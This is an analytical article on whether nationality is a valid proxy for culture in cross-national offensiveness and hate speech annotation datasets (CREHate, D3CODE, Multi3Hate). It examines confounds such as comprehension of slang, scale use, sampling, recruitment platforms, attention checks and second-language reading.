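# Nationality as a proxy for culture in cross-cultural offensiveness datasets

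## What a country difference in offensiveness ratings can mean

Offensiveness annotators review posts, comments or images from the internet and record whether each one is offensive or hateful. Most earn a small fee per task through an online platform. Researchers and companies use their answers to train software that filters such material and to check how well a language model recognises it. The builders of early datasets mostly treated annotators as interchangeable. More recently, several research groups have shown the same posts to people in different countries and interpreted each country's answers as the view of a culture. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on why the answers differ.

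Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, collected hate speech judgments in Australia, Britain, Singapore, the United States and South Africa. Their dataset, CREHate, includes a post from a British source that reads, after a masked user name, "A pikey calling someone uneducated. The irony is painful." *Pikey* is a British slur for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. Five people in each country judged whether the post was hate speech, and the answer that at least three of them gave became the majority label used to represent that country. The label was "hate" in Britain, Singapore, the United States and South Africa, and "non-hate" in Australia.

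A country gap is any difference between the ratings or labels that annotators from two countries give to the same posts. The obvious explanation for this one is that Australians find the word more acceptable. That would make it a norm disagreement, which is a country gap that exists because the two populations understand a post alike but hold different shared standards of what is acceptable to say. This is plausible because Travellers are a familiar target of abuse in Britain but a much less visible group in Australia, where the word may not carry the same taboo. But Travellers are hardly more visible in Singapore, where the label was "hate", so the labels alone are not enough to support this explanation.

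### Other ways to get the same labels

The annotators may have understood the post differently. Lee and colleagues point out that their example posts require local knowledge, in this case of slang. An annotator who doesn't know the word *pikey* could vote either way. One might take it for a nickname and see a joke about a hypocrite. Another might infer from the sentence structure that the writer is calling some group stupid, and vote "hate" without knowing which group.

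Two other posts in CREHate fit this explanation better. One calls the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation, and only the South African label was "hate". The other is a joke about trees in Harlem, and only the South African label was "non-hate". Readers can recognise the joke as racist only if they know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. About 77% of Lee and colleagues' South African annotators were Black, so tolerance of anti-Black jokes seems a less likely explanation.

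*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), a dataset of memes, contains a similar case. The caption on one image is about arriving just in time for New Year in Cologne, and Germany was the only one of five countries where it was labelled hate speech. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a national argument over refugees followed. Someone who didn't know this would read the caption as being about a party.

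Annotators can also agree that a post is offensive and still label it differently. The CREHate instructions define hate speech as offensive discourse that targets a group or an individual for inherent characteristics such as race or religion. An insult aimed at one person for other reasons belongs under "non-hate", however offensive it is. The pikey post mocks a single person by invoking a group. Australians who found it offensive but read it as a personal insult would have voted "non-hate", following the instructions as they understood them.

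On a graded scale, country averages can also differ because people use the scale differently. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had people in 21 countries rate English comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). Some people avoid the ends of a scale and others choose them readily. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, their averages will differ even where their norms do not. The differences in these ratings are small enough for this to matter. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same ratings, reports regional averages from 0.80 to 1.19, a range of about four tenths of a step. The D3CODE data files also include a yes/no version of the ratings, which counts 0 and 1 as not offensive and 2 or higher as offensive, so a habit of answering one step lower can change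 the label.

A country's label can also depend on which of its residents answered. One CREHate post complains that Malays act "holier than thou". It was labelled "hate" in Australia, Britain and South Africa but "non-hate" in Singapore, where annotators were the most likely of the four groups to have Malay neighbours. All the Singaporean annotators fell under the heading "Asian", which covers the country's Chinese majority and its Malay and Indian minorities. Five Malay Singaporeans might well have voted differently, and the result would still have been reported as Singapore's label.

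Davani and colleagues faced the same uncertainty on a larger scale. Their Chinese annotators gave average ratings below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina gave averages above 1.2. They offer two explanations and do not choose between them. China may have its own norms of language use, or the result may reflect who they happened to recruit there, since about two thirds of the Chinese annotators were between 30 and 50 years old. They found the Chinese results odd enough that they reran their regional comparison without them. The regional differences remained, so they did not depend on the Chinese ratings, but the rerun could not show why those ratings were low.

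Translation can also cause differences in ratings, though not for the pikey post, which everyone read in English. When a dataset is translated, annotators in different countries judge different words, and a translated caption can be coarser or milder than the original. Part of a gap between, say, Mexico and Germany may therefore come from the translation.

Finally, five people are very few. Suppose that in all five countries exactly 70% of the population would call a certain post hateful, so that the countries do not differ at all. If *p* is that share, a panel of five people drawn at random arrives at the label "hate" with probability

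*q* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

which is about 0.84 for *p* = 0.7. Two countries then receive different labels with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 27%. The probability that exactly one of the five countries comes out as "non-hate" and the other four as "hate", the pattern of the pikey post, is 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*), or about 40%. If 80% of each population would call the post hateful, the figure is still 23%. It falls to about 4% only when the share reaches 90%.

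So even if the countries' populations were identical, one country would often dissent on a moderately divisive post. Australia's label alone does not show whether its five annotators split three to two or were unanimous. Lee and colleagues compared the countries with randomly mixed groups of annotators across the whole dataset, and found that the countries agreed with each other less on average than the random groups did. This is evidence that something besides chance separates the countries, but it does not show on which posts that accounts for the difference.

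Differences in understanding, in the use of the question or scale, in the people sampled and in the translated text are confounds, meaning causes other than different norms that differ between the country samples and can produce a country gap. A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a confound if the additional annotators come from the same pool and read the same text. It may make matters worse, because the gap will be statistically secure while its cause is still unknown.

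### Norm disagreement and cultural bias

Researchers usually build these datasets with language models in mind. A model is culturally biased if it systematically judges posts by one population's standards rather than another's. Lee and colleagues found that the answers of OpenAI's GPT models matched labels from Anglosphere countries more often than labels from Singapore, and concluded that the models had this bias. Bui and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about models that read images, which mostly matched American labels best.

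A norm disagreement is a difference between two populations' standards, and it exists independently of any language model. Cultural bias is a model's tendency to match one population's standards better than the other's. People confuse the two because both are measured with the same country labels, and because cultural bias requires a norm disagreement, since a model's ratings cannot fit American standards better than Singaporean ones on a post where the standards are the same. But the model's score will also differ between the countries if the labels differ for a reason other than a norm disagreement.

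Suppose Americans and Singaporeans have identical standards for what is offensive. They label 100 posts, but ten of these are offensive only because of American slang that the Singaporean annotators don't know, so they label those ten harmless. A model that knows the slang and applies the shared standards without error will match the American labels on all 100 posts and the Singaporean labels on 90. The ten-point difference looks like cultural bias, but it comes only from the annotators not knowing the slang. Scores can also be equal when standards differ. If the two populations have different standards for 20 of the posts, and the model matches the American labels on ten of these and the Singaporean labels on the other ten, its scores will be equal, and an analyst who looks only at the scores will miss the disagreement.

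How to respond to a lower Singaporean score depends on its cause. If Singaporeans do tolerate such posts, a company would be right to make its filter more lenient in Singapore. If the annotators merely did not know the slang, a more lenient filter would let slurs through to readers who do know it.

### Three datasets and what they asked

CREHate, D3CODE and Multi3Hate all put the same material before annotators in several countries, but their results are not interchangeable.

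| | D3CODE | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 4,554 comments | 1,580 posts | 300 memes, each in five languages |
| Language | English in every country | English in every country | English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Mandarin |
| Countries | 21, in eight regions | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | China, Germany, India, Mexico, United States |
| Annotators | 4,309 | 1,061 | 445 |
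| Question | How offensive, from 0 to 4 | Hate or non-hate | Hate or non-hate |
| Judgements per item | At least three per region | Five per country | At least five per country |

D3CODE is the broadest dataset. Davani and colleagues took its comments from two collections by Jigsaw, a Google unit, whose annotators had already scored them for toxicity. Half of the comments had average toxicity scores near the middle of the range, so they are likely to divide people. Another 40% mention identities of gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% express various moral sentiments. Each annotator rated 40 comments, including five plainly harmless ones to check attention. Half of the annotators first read a definition of "extremely offensive" that centred on profanity, rudeness and insult, while the rest relied on their own understanding of the term. Annotators could mark any comment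 they did not understand.

D3CODE's minimum of three judgements per comment (last row of the table) applies to each region, not each country, so a comment's ratings from Western Europe might come from two Britons and a German, or from three people in the Netherlands. The dataset can be used to compare how strict British and German raters are on average, over many comments, but it can seldom show that they disagree about a particular comment, as CREHate and Multi3Hate are designed to do.

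Lee and colleagues built CREHate from 980 posts in an existing, mostly American collection and another 600 from Reddit and YouTube. The 600 comprised 150 each for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, found with search words supplied by local people. To choose each country's 150, they collected two trial judgements per post from people in that country, then kept 50 posts with no votes for "hate", 50 with one and 50 with two. They did this to balance hateful and harmless material, but it also meant that two people from the same country had already disagreed about a third of the local posts. A majority vote among five people is least stable on posts like these.

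Annotators for CREHate could answer "I don't know", and did so in about 3 to 7% of cases. This low rate is weak evidence that they understood the posts, because the instructions encouraged them to choose "hate" or "non-hate" as far as possible and warned that Lee and colleagues might reject their work if they repeatedly answered "I don't know".

The same instructions include the line "Try to think how the people from your nationality would think", which changes what the dataset measures. An annotator who follows it reports a belief about compatriots, which can differ from a personal reaction. This has some merit for a study of norms, because norms are shared standards and people often know what their compatriots find unacceptable even when they do not mind it themselves. But it also encourages annotators to answer as they imagine a typical Australian or Singaporean would. If many do, opinion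 within each country will look more uniform than it is, and the differences between countries will look larger. The five-point question in D3CODE does not include this instruction.

The two English datasets also record different judgments, offensiveness in D3CODE and hate speech in CREHate. Swearing aimed at nobody in particular can score high for offensiveness in D3CODE but is "non-hate" under the CREHate definition. A politely worded claim that some ethnic group is inferior could get a low offensiveness score in D3CODE and still count as hate in CREHate. A country that looks lenient in one dataset may therefore not look lenient in the other.

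Multi3Hate extends the design of CREHate to pictures and other languages. Bui and colleagues collected English memes on religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people and political issues such as policing and feminism. They had the captions translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and for each language they recruited annotators from the country with the most native speakers. Only annotators in Mexico read the Spanish memes and only annotators in Germany read the German ones, so comparing the two countries' ratings also means comparing two languages.

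### Country as a stand-in for culture

None of the three groups of researchers believes that a country is a culture. Lee and colleagues come closest, writing that they "align culture with nationality". They concede that this may miss much of the cultural life inside each country, but defend it as a starting point for more detailed work. In their limitations section, they name Singapore as a country whose ethnic groups deserve separate study. Their defence is reasonable if the more detailed work follows and readers do not mistake the starting point for a result.

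Bui and colleagues justify using the annotators' country "as a cultural proxy" by citing earlier research that did so, including CREHate. Lee and colleagues had offered the proxy in CREHate as a first step. Within a year it had become a practice justified by precedent, though nobody had tested it in between. Bui and colleagues list equating culture with country among their limitations, and give India, with its thousands of ethnic and tribal groups, as an example of what this leaves out.

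Davani and colleagues were the most cautious about using country as a proxy for culture. They grouped their 21 countries into eight regions, loosely following a United Nations scheme, and say they picked the countries partly for cultural variety and partly because earlier projects had found annotators there. They call a country "rarely a monolith" and warn that the people who take such work may belong to particular social strata and subcultures. More usefully, they also had every annotator complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements yield scores for concern with care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers can use those scores to test whether two people from one country who differ in their values also differ in their ratings. Davani and colleagues report that individual values mattered more than geography.

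When a region combines different cultures, its average rating may not describe any of its member countries. Singapore, for example, is grouped with India in an "Indian Cultural Sphere", although most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, while China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam make up the "Sinosphere".

"Nationality" only loosely describes what these projects recorded. For CREHate, Lee and colleagues required annotators to hold the country's nationality, live there and have spent most of their life there. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues recruited by residence alone, and their data files list each person's country of residence. The difference between nationality and residence is slight in many places but large in the Gulf, because most residents of the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are foreign nationals. These two countries supplied 291 of the 516 annotators in the region that D3CODE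 labels "Arab Culture". For Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues began with rules much like CREHate's but dropped the residence requirement for India and China when they ran out of recruits. An Indian citizen who grew up in Delhi and now works in Dubai could therefore have represented India in Multi3Hate and Arab culture in D3CODE.

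## Recruiting annotators who can stand for a country

To get ratings of English comments from Brazil, Egypt and Vietnam, a researcher has to find people in those countries who read English well. This requirement protects the quality of the answers, but it also limits which Brazilians, Egyptians and Vietnamese can take part. Most participants are not reading in their first language, which may change how strongly an insult affects them. Both effects can produce differences between countries' ratings, and they are hard to reduce together because a stricter English test improves comprehension but makes the sample less representative of the country.

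### Who reads English well enough to take part

Requiring annotators to read English excludes hardly anyone in the United States, but in some other countries it admits only a well-schooled, mostly urban minority. In India and Nigeria, English is the language of universities and the higher courts, and people who left school early often read little of it. In Brazil, English has no official role, and people who read it easily have usually had a good school, private lessons or a job that requires it.

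Sampling only the English-reading minority skews the results if its standards differ from everyone else's, and there is no reason to assume they are the same. If Indian graduates mind jokes about religion less than other Indians do, an English-reading sample will make India look closer to the United States than it is. If they mind jokes about caste more, the sample will make India look further from the United States on those posts. Researchers need ratings from the people left out to tell which way the results are skewed.

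Davani and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. For D3CODE they admitted only people who reported "high" proficiency in reading and writing English. They suspected that proficiency would be related to social position, so they also asked annotators to place themselves on a scale of socio-economic status. The regional differences in ratings remained after accounting for status, which counts against the explanation that some regions simply supplied more rich or poor annotators. But because all the annotators reported good English, this analysis cannot show how people without English would have answered.

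D3CODE used English everywhere to imitate ordinary annotation work, in which people around the world label English text whether or not it is their language. The dataset is well designed to show what such a workforce produces, but treating the same ratings as the view of Egypt or Brazil is a problem.

Recruitment can favour educated annotators even when the task doesn't require English. For Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues showed Indian annotators memes in Hindi and Chinese annotators memes in Mandarin. Yet 94% of the Indians and 93% of the Chinese had a university degree, compared with 54% of the Americans. About 60% of the Chinese had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 17% of the Americans. The likely cause is Prolific, the platform where they found all their annotators, which has an English-language website and had too few Indian and Chinese recruits. The Chinese labelled 63%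 of the memes as hate speech and the Americans 51%, but this gap may reflect education as well as nationality.

Two samples with similar shares of graduates may not represent their countries equally well. In CREHate, 54% of the South African annotators and 47% of the Americans had at least a bachelor's degree. Degrees are much rarer in South Africa than in the United States, so the South African sample differs more from its population in education than the American one does.

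Education seems to be related to the labels. Lee and colleagues found differences in CREHate's labels by country and education (both *p* < 0.001), race (*p* = 0.002) and gender (*p* = 0.006), but not by the other traits they recorded, including age. However, they tested each trait separately, and the traits overlap with country. For example, all the Singaporeans were Asian, and most of the Black annotators were South African. Country may therefore explain some of the differences by education or race, and vice versa.

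### Swearwords in a later language

People who learned English after another language may know exactly what a swearword means and still feel less when they read it. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues with native speakers of Turkish who also knew English. The experimenters presented taboo words in both languages and measured electrodermal activity, the change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies emotional arousal. The Turkish words produced the stronger response. Poor vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because the participants knew the words in both languages and familiarity with a word had no effect on the response. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* proposes that the sound or spelling of a swearword comes to trigger a negative emotion independently of its meaning.

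Researchers disagree about why a first language has more emotional force. *Social acquisition context matters* tests the idea that words gain more emotional meaning when people learn them in emotional situations, such as a family quarrel, than when they learn them from a textbook. Surveys by the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele fit this idea. People generally report a stronger emotional connection to their first language, but those who speak a later language with a romantic partner say the later one is their most emotional. Other researchers think the cause is the age at which someone learned the language, or how well they know it. If proficiency is the cause, a harder English test for annotators would remove much of the problem. If age or setting is the cause, an annotator could pass any test and still react less to a slur than someone who first heard it in a playground.

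Native speakers don't all react alike either. In *Social acquisition context matters*, speakers of American English saw American and British taboo words, and their neural responses increased only for the American ones. Annotators who are all native English speakers could therefore still respond differently to one country's slurs, depending on which country they come from.

These findings concern single words, and mostly bodily responses or reported feelings. They do not show that second-language readers give whole posts lower offensiveness ratings, since an annotator can know that a word is a grave insult and choose the top of the scale without feeling anything. Second-language readers may also rate some posts too severely. According to *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms. Emotion-Related Language Choice Revisited*, non-native speakers learn foreign swearwords fairly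 quickly but usually lack the knowledge to use them appropriately. A reader without that knowledge might miss that a swearword is friendly or used only for emphasis, and mark as offensive a comment that would not bother a native speaker.

Weaker emotional responses to a later-learned language cannot be the main cause of the regional differences in D3CODE. Annotators in the Arab and Latin American regions, most of whom presumably learned English after another language, gave the highest average ratings, 1.19 and 1.13. Those in Oceania, where most people grow up with English, averaged 0.80. Weaker responses would push the averages in the opposite direction. Only the Sinosphere's average, also 0.80, fits that explanation. If the effect does lower ratings wherever English is a later language, the Arab and Latin American averages would be even further above Oceania's without it.

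A simple precaution is to ask every annotator when and where they learned English and which language they speak at home. Samples from Singapore, India and South Africa will usually include both people who grew up with English and people who learned it at school. If these two groups rate the same posts differently within one country, part of the gap between that country and Australia may come from how people read the posts rather than from their norms.

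### Deciding who counts as a national

The three projects used different rules to decide who could represent a country.

| | D3CODE | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Not a condition | Must match | Must match |
| Residence | Must match | Must match | Must match, later relaxed for India and China |
| Most of life in the country | Not a condition | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Self-reported high proficiency in English | No separate condition | Native speaker of the language of the memes |
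| Self-description | None | None | "Monocultural" |
| Recruitment | One online survey pool | Prolific, MTurk, Tictag | Prolific |

CREHate's rules exclude recent arrivals and emigrants, which makes sense if people learn norms by living among others who hold them. The rules don't address annotators who read English as a second language, even though Lee and colleagues chose Singapore and South Africa partly because English is an official language there but not necessarily people's main one. Multi3Hate avoids this problem by giving all annotators text in their native language, but this means that language and country change together.

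Bui and colleagues also required annotators to identify as monocultural in relation to their country. A person with ties to two countries might judge a meme by the standards of either, so this rule makes differences between countries clearer. But a German citizen with Turkish parents is also someone a German content filter has to serve. Compared with a cross-section of a country's citizens, annotators chosen this way will usually agree more with each other and differ more from those of other countries. All 103 German annotators were White and none gave Islam as their religion, although the memes include jokes about Muslims and Middle Eastern people. Prolific's membership and chance may have contributed to this result, but the monocultural rule makes such a sample more likely.

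Relaxing the residence rule for India and China let in emigrants, who had the means to leave and who encounter another country's norms every day. If many of them live in the West and have moved towards its norms, the Indian and Chinese labels will understate the difference from the American ones. But emigrants who still claim a single culture after years abroad may be unusually attached to the standards of home. An analyst could check whether emigrants label differently by comparing them with annotators at home, if the project records where each person lives and recruits enough of both.

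### When each country has its own platform

For CREHate, Lee and colleagues used whichever platform had enough people in each country. They recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans on Prolific, Singaporeans on Tictag, and Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. On MTurk they admitted only "Masters", workers with a long record of good work, so the American labels come from experienced annotators.

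The samples also differed in age. About 73% of the South Africans were in their twenties, compared with 60% of the Singaporeans and 3% of the Americans. About 30% of the Americans were 50 or older, compared with 5% of the South Africans. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using a single platform in each country may have introduced bias, because platforms attract different users.

The Singaporean annotators were recruited through Tictag and the British annotators through Prolific, so any difference between their labels combines the effects of country and recruitment platform. Recruiting more annotators through Tictag would not separate the two effects.

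The agreement figures allow a partial check on whether MTurk and Prolific annotators label differently. If they differed greatly, the labels from American MTurk workers should agree poorly with those from British Prolific users, but they agree somewhat better than randomly mixed groups of annotators do. The platform therefore probably has a modest effect for this pair, unless it cancels a difference between the countries. Samples from the same platform can also differ. The British and South African annotators both came from Prolific, but the British agreed more among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.425 against 0.351 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). No such check exists for Singapore, which is the only country on Tictag and has the labels that differ most from everyone else's.

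Singapore's labels also come from the fewest people. Each country's annotators had to supply five judgments on each of 1,580 posts, or 7,900 in all. The 103 Singaporeans therefore averaged about 77 judgments each, and the 405 Britons about 20. As a result, one unusually strict Singaporean affects almost four times as many posts as one unusually strict Briton.

A small bridging sample would have helped to estimate the platform effect. If 50 Britons on MTurk had labelled a few hundred of the posts that Britons on Prolific labelled, researchers could have compared the two groups with country held constant. A few dozen people from any second platform could provide the same comparison for Singapore.

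### The Chinese sample in D3CODE

Davani and colleagues recruited all D3CODE annotators through the same online survey pool. They avoided dedicated annotation platforms because few cover many cultures and their workers have training or experience that can affect how they do the task. Using a single pool removes differences in interface and working habits, but the kind of person it reaches still differs between countries.

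This is clearest in the Chinese sample, where two thirds of the 176 annotators were between 30 and 50 and only 14% were 30 or younger. In every other country, the 30-to-50 group made up half of the sample or less. In Vietnam, which is in the same region, 71.5% of annotators were 30 or younger.

The project set age quotas for regions rather than countries. At most 60% of a region's annotators could be 18 to 30 years old, and at least 15% had to be 50 or older. The Sinosphere could meet both quotas with young annotators from Vietnam and older ones from Japan, whatever the ages of those from China. Some regions still missed the quota for older annotators. People aged 50 or older made up 13% of the annotators in Latin America and 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa, including six people in Ghana.

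Age alone cannot explain why the Chinese ratings were so low. Suppose that 30-to-50-year-olds everywhere give lower ratings than other people, and that countries differ only in their share of annotators in that age group, which is about 66% in China and about 35% in a typical country. For China's average to be 0.4 below the typical country's, people in that group would have to rate about 1.3 points lower than everyone else (0.4 divided by the difference in shares, 0.315). That is more than three times the range of the regional averages. An age effect that large would also have made the regional differences change noticeably when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, but they hardly changed.

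The age distribution suggests that the Chinese annotators came from an unusual part of the population, which may be unusual in other ways too. Their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire also suggest this. In the other regions, people who scored higher on care for others tended to give higher offensiveness ratings. In the Sinosphere the relation was reversed, which Davani and colleagues attribute to the data from China. An unusual sample could explain the reversal, but so could careless answers or a real difference in what people think caring for others requires.

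### Control items that remove people

D3CODE's attention checks are better at catching carelessness that raises a country's average than carelessness that lowers it. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed on even one of five harmless control comments, for which the correct answer was always "not offensive at all". An annotator who clicks at random will almost certainly fail, but one who clicks "not offensive at all" every time without reading will pass. They also removed people who gave similar answers to all items, but an annotator who mostly chose the lowest rating and varied it now and then could still get through.

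Control items can also remove careful annotators. One item reads "The NY Times yesterday had a rebuttal by the Iranian UN ambassador." An annotator in the Gulf might find this slightly provocative and choose 1 instead of 0. Another item begins with "Ditto", which a good reader of English might not know. "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on" can sound dismissive.

If a careful annotator has a probability *e* of missing any one item, the probability of removal is

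1 − (1 − *e*)⁵

With *e* at 2% this is about 10%, and with *e* at 8% it is about 34%. A small difference between countries in how people read or use the scale therefore becomes a large difference in who stays. If the check removes people who see offence readily, it lowers the average in the stricter country and hides part of a real difference. If it removes weaker readers of English, it skews the sample further towards educated people. Davani and colleagues give no failure counts by country, so neither effect can be ruled out. They also removed annotators who were slower than expected, which raises a similar worry because people tend to read more slowly in a language they learned later.

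If annotators were allowed one mistake in five items, the probability of removal would fall to about 0.4% for the annotator who misses 2% of items and to about 5% for the one who misses 8%. Bui and colleagues required annotators to follow one explicit instruction to pick a certain answer, but allowed one mistake on three other items taken from the examples explained at the start of the survey. Lee and colleagues allowed no mistakes on two explicit instructions and two posts on which annotators from all five countries had agreed. Using such posts can catch people who always choose "non-hate", provided that at least one post is hateful, but it also removes anyone who sincerely disagrees with the international consensus, which makes the countries look more alike. Whichever rule a project adopts, it should publish the number of people removed in each country.

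### Who admits to not understanding

Davani and colleagues found that annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose D3CODE's option "I do not understand this message" most often, for about 6% of comments. The figure was 4% in the Indian Cultural Sphere, 3% in the Arab and Latin American regions, and 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest that the use of English text may explain these differences, but difficulty with English alone would produce the reverse order, with second-language readers choosing the option most often.

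The make-up of the samples explains little of the four-percentage-point gap between Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa. Women chose the option more often than men (5% against 3%), and people aged 50 or older chose it slightly more often than younger people (5% against 4%). Oceania's sample had more women and more older people than Sub-Saharan Africa's, but at these rates that accounts for about half a percentage point of the gap.

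Fluent readers may admit confusion more often because they notice it more often. A native speaker who meets an unfamiliar name or half a quotation can tell that something is missing. A second-language reader, who is used to guessing at words, may settle on a plausible meaning and move on. The screening probably adds to this difference, because people who got the job by reporting a high level of English have a reason not to say that they can't follow a text, especially if they depend on the money, while nobody would question an American's English.

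CREHate's "I don't know" option supports the view that these answers partly measure willingness to admit confusion. Within a country, use of the option seems to track comprehension. Lee and colleagues report that Australians chose it for 14% of judgments on South African posts but only 5% on Australian ones, and the British figures follow the same pattern. It is a poor measure for comparing countries. Americans chose it for 3.4% of judgments on South African posts and South Africans for 4.3%, yet the Americans are unlikely to have understood these posts better. Lee and colleagues suspect that MTurk Masters, as experienced annotators, avoid the option. Over the whole dataset, Americans chose it for 2.7% of judgments, less than half the rate of any other country.

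If countries differ in how readily their annotators admit confusion, removing the admitted cases, as Davani and colleagues did, can make the samples less comparable. Suppose that annotators in North America and in Sub-Saharan Africa (Ghana and Nigeria) both fail to understand 8% of comments, but admit it for 6% and 2% respectively. Once the admitted cases are removed, guesses make up about 2% of the North American ratings and 6% of the African ones. If a guess is on average one point higher than an informed rating, the guesses create a gap of only 0.04 between the two averages. But if the African annotators fail to understand 25% of comments and still admit it for only 2%, the gap is about 0.2, half the range of the regional averages. The effect could be far larger on a single post full of foreign references.

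Testing comprehension directly is more reliable than counting on annotators to say when they don't understand a post. After some of the posts, researchers can ask annotators to choose the best of three paraphrases. If people in one country seldom say that they don't understand but often choose the wrong paraphrase, many of their ratings are guesses.

### What quotas, tests and weights can repair

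Quotas work best if they apply to each country and cover the traits that recruitment distorts most. D3CODE's quotas covered age and gender but not education, which is probably where an English requirement distorts the sample most. A quota for Indians without a degree is hard to fill if the task is in English. A project that fills it will recruit the few who read English well, and they may not resemble other Indians without a degree.

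Recruiting from a single platform in all countries, or using a bridging sample where that is impossible, deals with differences in working habits and interface. But it does not ensure that the platform's members in each country are equally typical of that country, as the Chinese sample shows.

A short vocabulary test is better than asking people to rate their own English, because people in different countries may mean different things by "high". But such tests cover ordinary words and are a poor measure of how well someone knows slang or insults. Using a test as an entry requirement would narrow the sample further, so it is more useful to admit everyone who can manage the task and keep the score as data. If ratings within Brazil vary with the score, language probably contributes to the gap between Brazil and Britain. If they do not, weak English becomes a less likely explanation, at least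 over the range of ability in the sample.

Reweighting corrects a sample after it has been collected by giving each annotator a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Members of underrepresented groups therefore count for more. We can see what this can and cannot correct in an invented country where 40% of adults are under 35 and one in five adults in every age group reads English. The ratings below are what each group would give a certain post if everyone could read it in their own language.

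| Group | Share of adults | Share of sample | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, reads English | 8% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 35 or older, reads English | 12% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Under 35, does not read English | 32% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 35 or older, does not read English | 48% | 0% | 3.0 |

A survey in English reaches 100 people, 80 of them under 35, and their average rating is 1.2. To correct for age, the analyst gives each younger person a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each older person a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The average rises to 1.6, which is the true figure for adults who read English. But because the 20 older people now carry most of the weight, the estimate is only about as precise as one from a well-balanced sample of 50.

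The average for all adults, however, is 2.4. Weighting can't correct the remaining error, because the sample contains nobody from the two groups that don't read English. The analyst could assume that people of the same age answer alike whether or not they read English, but that is false in this country, and the analyst couldn't discover this from the sample. Suppose a second country also has an average of 2.4, and everyone there reads English. An age-weighted comparison would show a gap of 0.8 points between the two populations, even though their average standards are the same.

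Real samples can also have too few people in some groups for weighting to help. Weighting older Ghanaians correctly in D3CODE would mean relying on six people. In CREHate, five of the 166 Americans were in their twenties. If they did an even share of the work, about 86% of the posts had no American of that age among the five annotators, so most majority labels include no young American vote that could be given more weight.

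To include people who do not read English, a project has to translate the posts, which brings its own problems. Otherwise, it should describe its Indian results as those of English-reading Indians who take online surveys, and leave open how far other Indians would agree.

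## Choosing posts when English differs between countries

CREHate and D3CODE gave every annotator the same English text, so translation cannot explain the differences in their ratings. But Australian, Indian and Singapore English differ in grammar, usage and vocabulary, including slang and insults. People in Perth will usually understand a post full of Australian slang better than people in Singapore will. The choice of posts therefore affects how much the countries seem to disagree and which of them look lenient.

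### Why the same word gets different ratings

A Briton and an Australian may rate a word differently because one of them has never come across it, because it means something else in Australia, or because they understand it the same way but one finds it harsher. Only the last of these can be a disagreement about norms.

Annotators who don't know a word may notice and say so, but they are less likely to notice when a familiar word has a different meaning in another country. *Fanny* is a mild word for the buttocks in American English and a vulgar word for the vulva in British English. An American who reads it in a British insult has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, and so won't press an "I do not understand" button.

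Some slurs are harder to classify. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of *Paki*, a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. A Pakistani annotator who gives a low offensiveness rating to a British post containing the word knows whom it refers to, but may not know that the British writer is probably expressing contempt. In that case, the rating would not show whether Pakistanis accept contempt for Pakistanis. To understand a slur, an annotator has to know both which group it names and how people in the writer's country use it.

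For *British ‘Bollocks’ versus American ‘Jerk’*, Dewaele (2015) asked 414 native speakers of British English and 556 of American English to rate 30 negative words from a corpus of British texts, ranging from mild to taboo. Participants separately rated how well they understood each word, how offensive they found it and how often they used it. The British gave four words, including *bollocks*, significantly higher offensiveness scores than the Americans did, while the Americans gave higher scores to a third of the words, including *jerk*. The British also reported understanding nearly half of the words better, which is unsurprising because the words came from British texts.

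The British used *bollocks* more than the Americans did and also found it more offensive. The Americans likewise used *jerk* more and found it more offensive. This counts against the idea that people use a word freely because they think it harmless. A likelier explanation is that words learned in childhood have stronger emotional force. Dewaele interprets the results as differences in the meanings and concepts that the two groups attach to the words. If he is right, many of the gaps between the groups are not disagreements about norms, even though everyone in the study was a native English speaker.

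His results also show that the choice of words in a dataset can affect which nationality looks strict. Including many words like *bollocks* would have that effect for the British, and many words like *jerk* would for the Americans. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they swore, so neither impression would reflect a general difference in how much people swear.

Broadcasting regulators also ask the public about individual words. Ofcom's *offensive language quick reference guide* (2021) summarises research for the British regulator on how acceptable particular words are on television and radio. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) draws on a March 2026 survey, 24 focus groups and ten interviews. For the first time, the accompanying guide rates each term separately for before and after the watershed,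 the evening hour after which British broadcasters may show material unsuitable for children.

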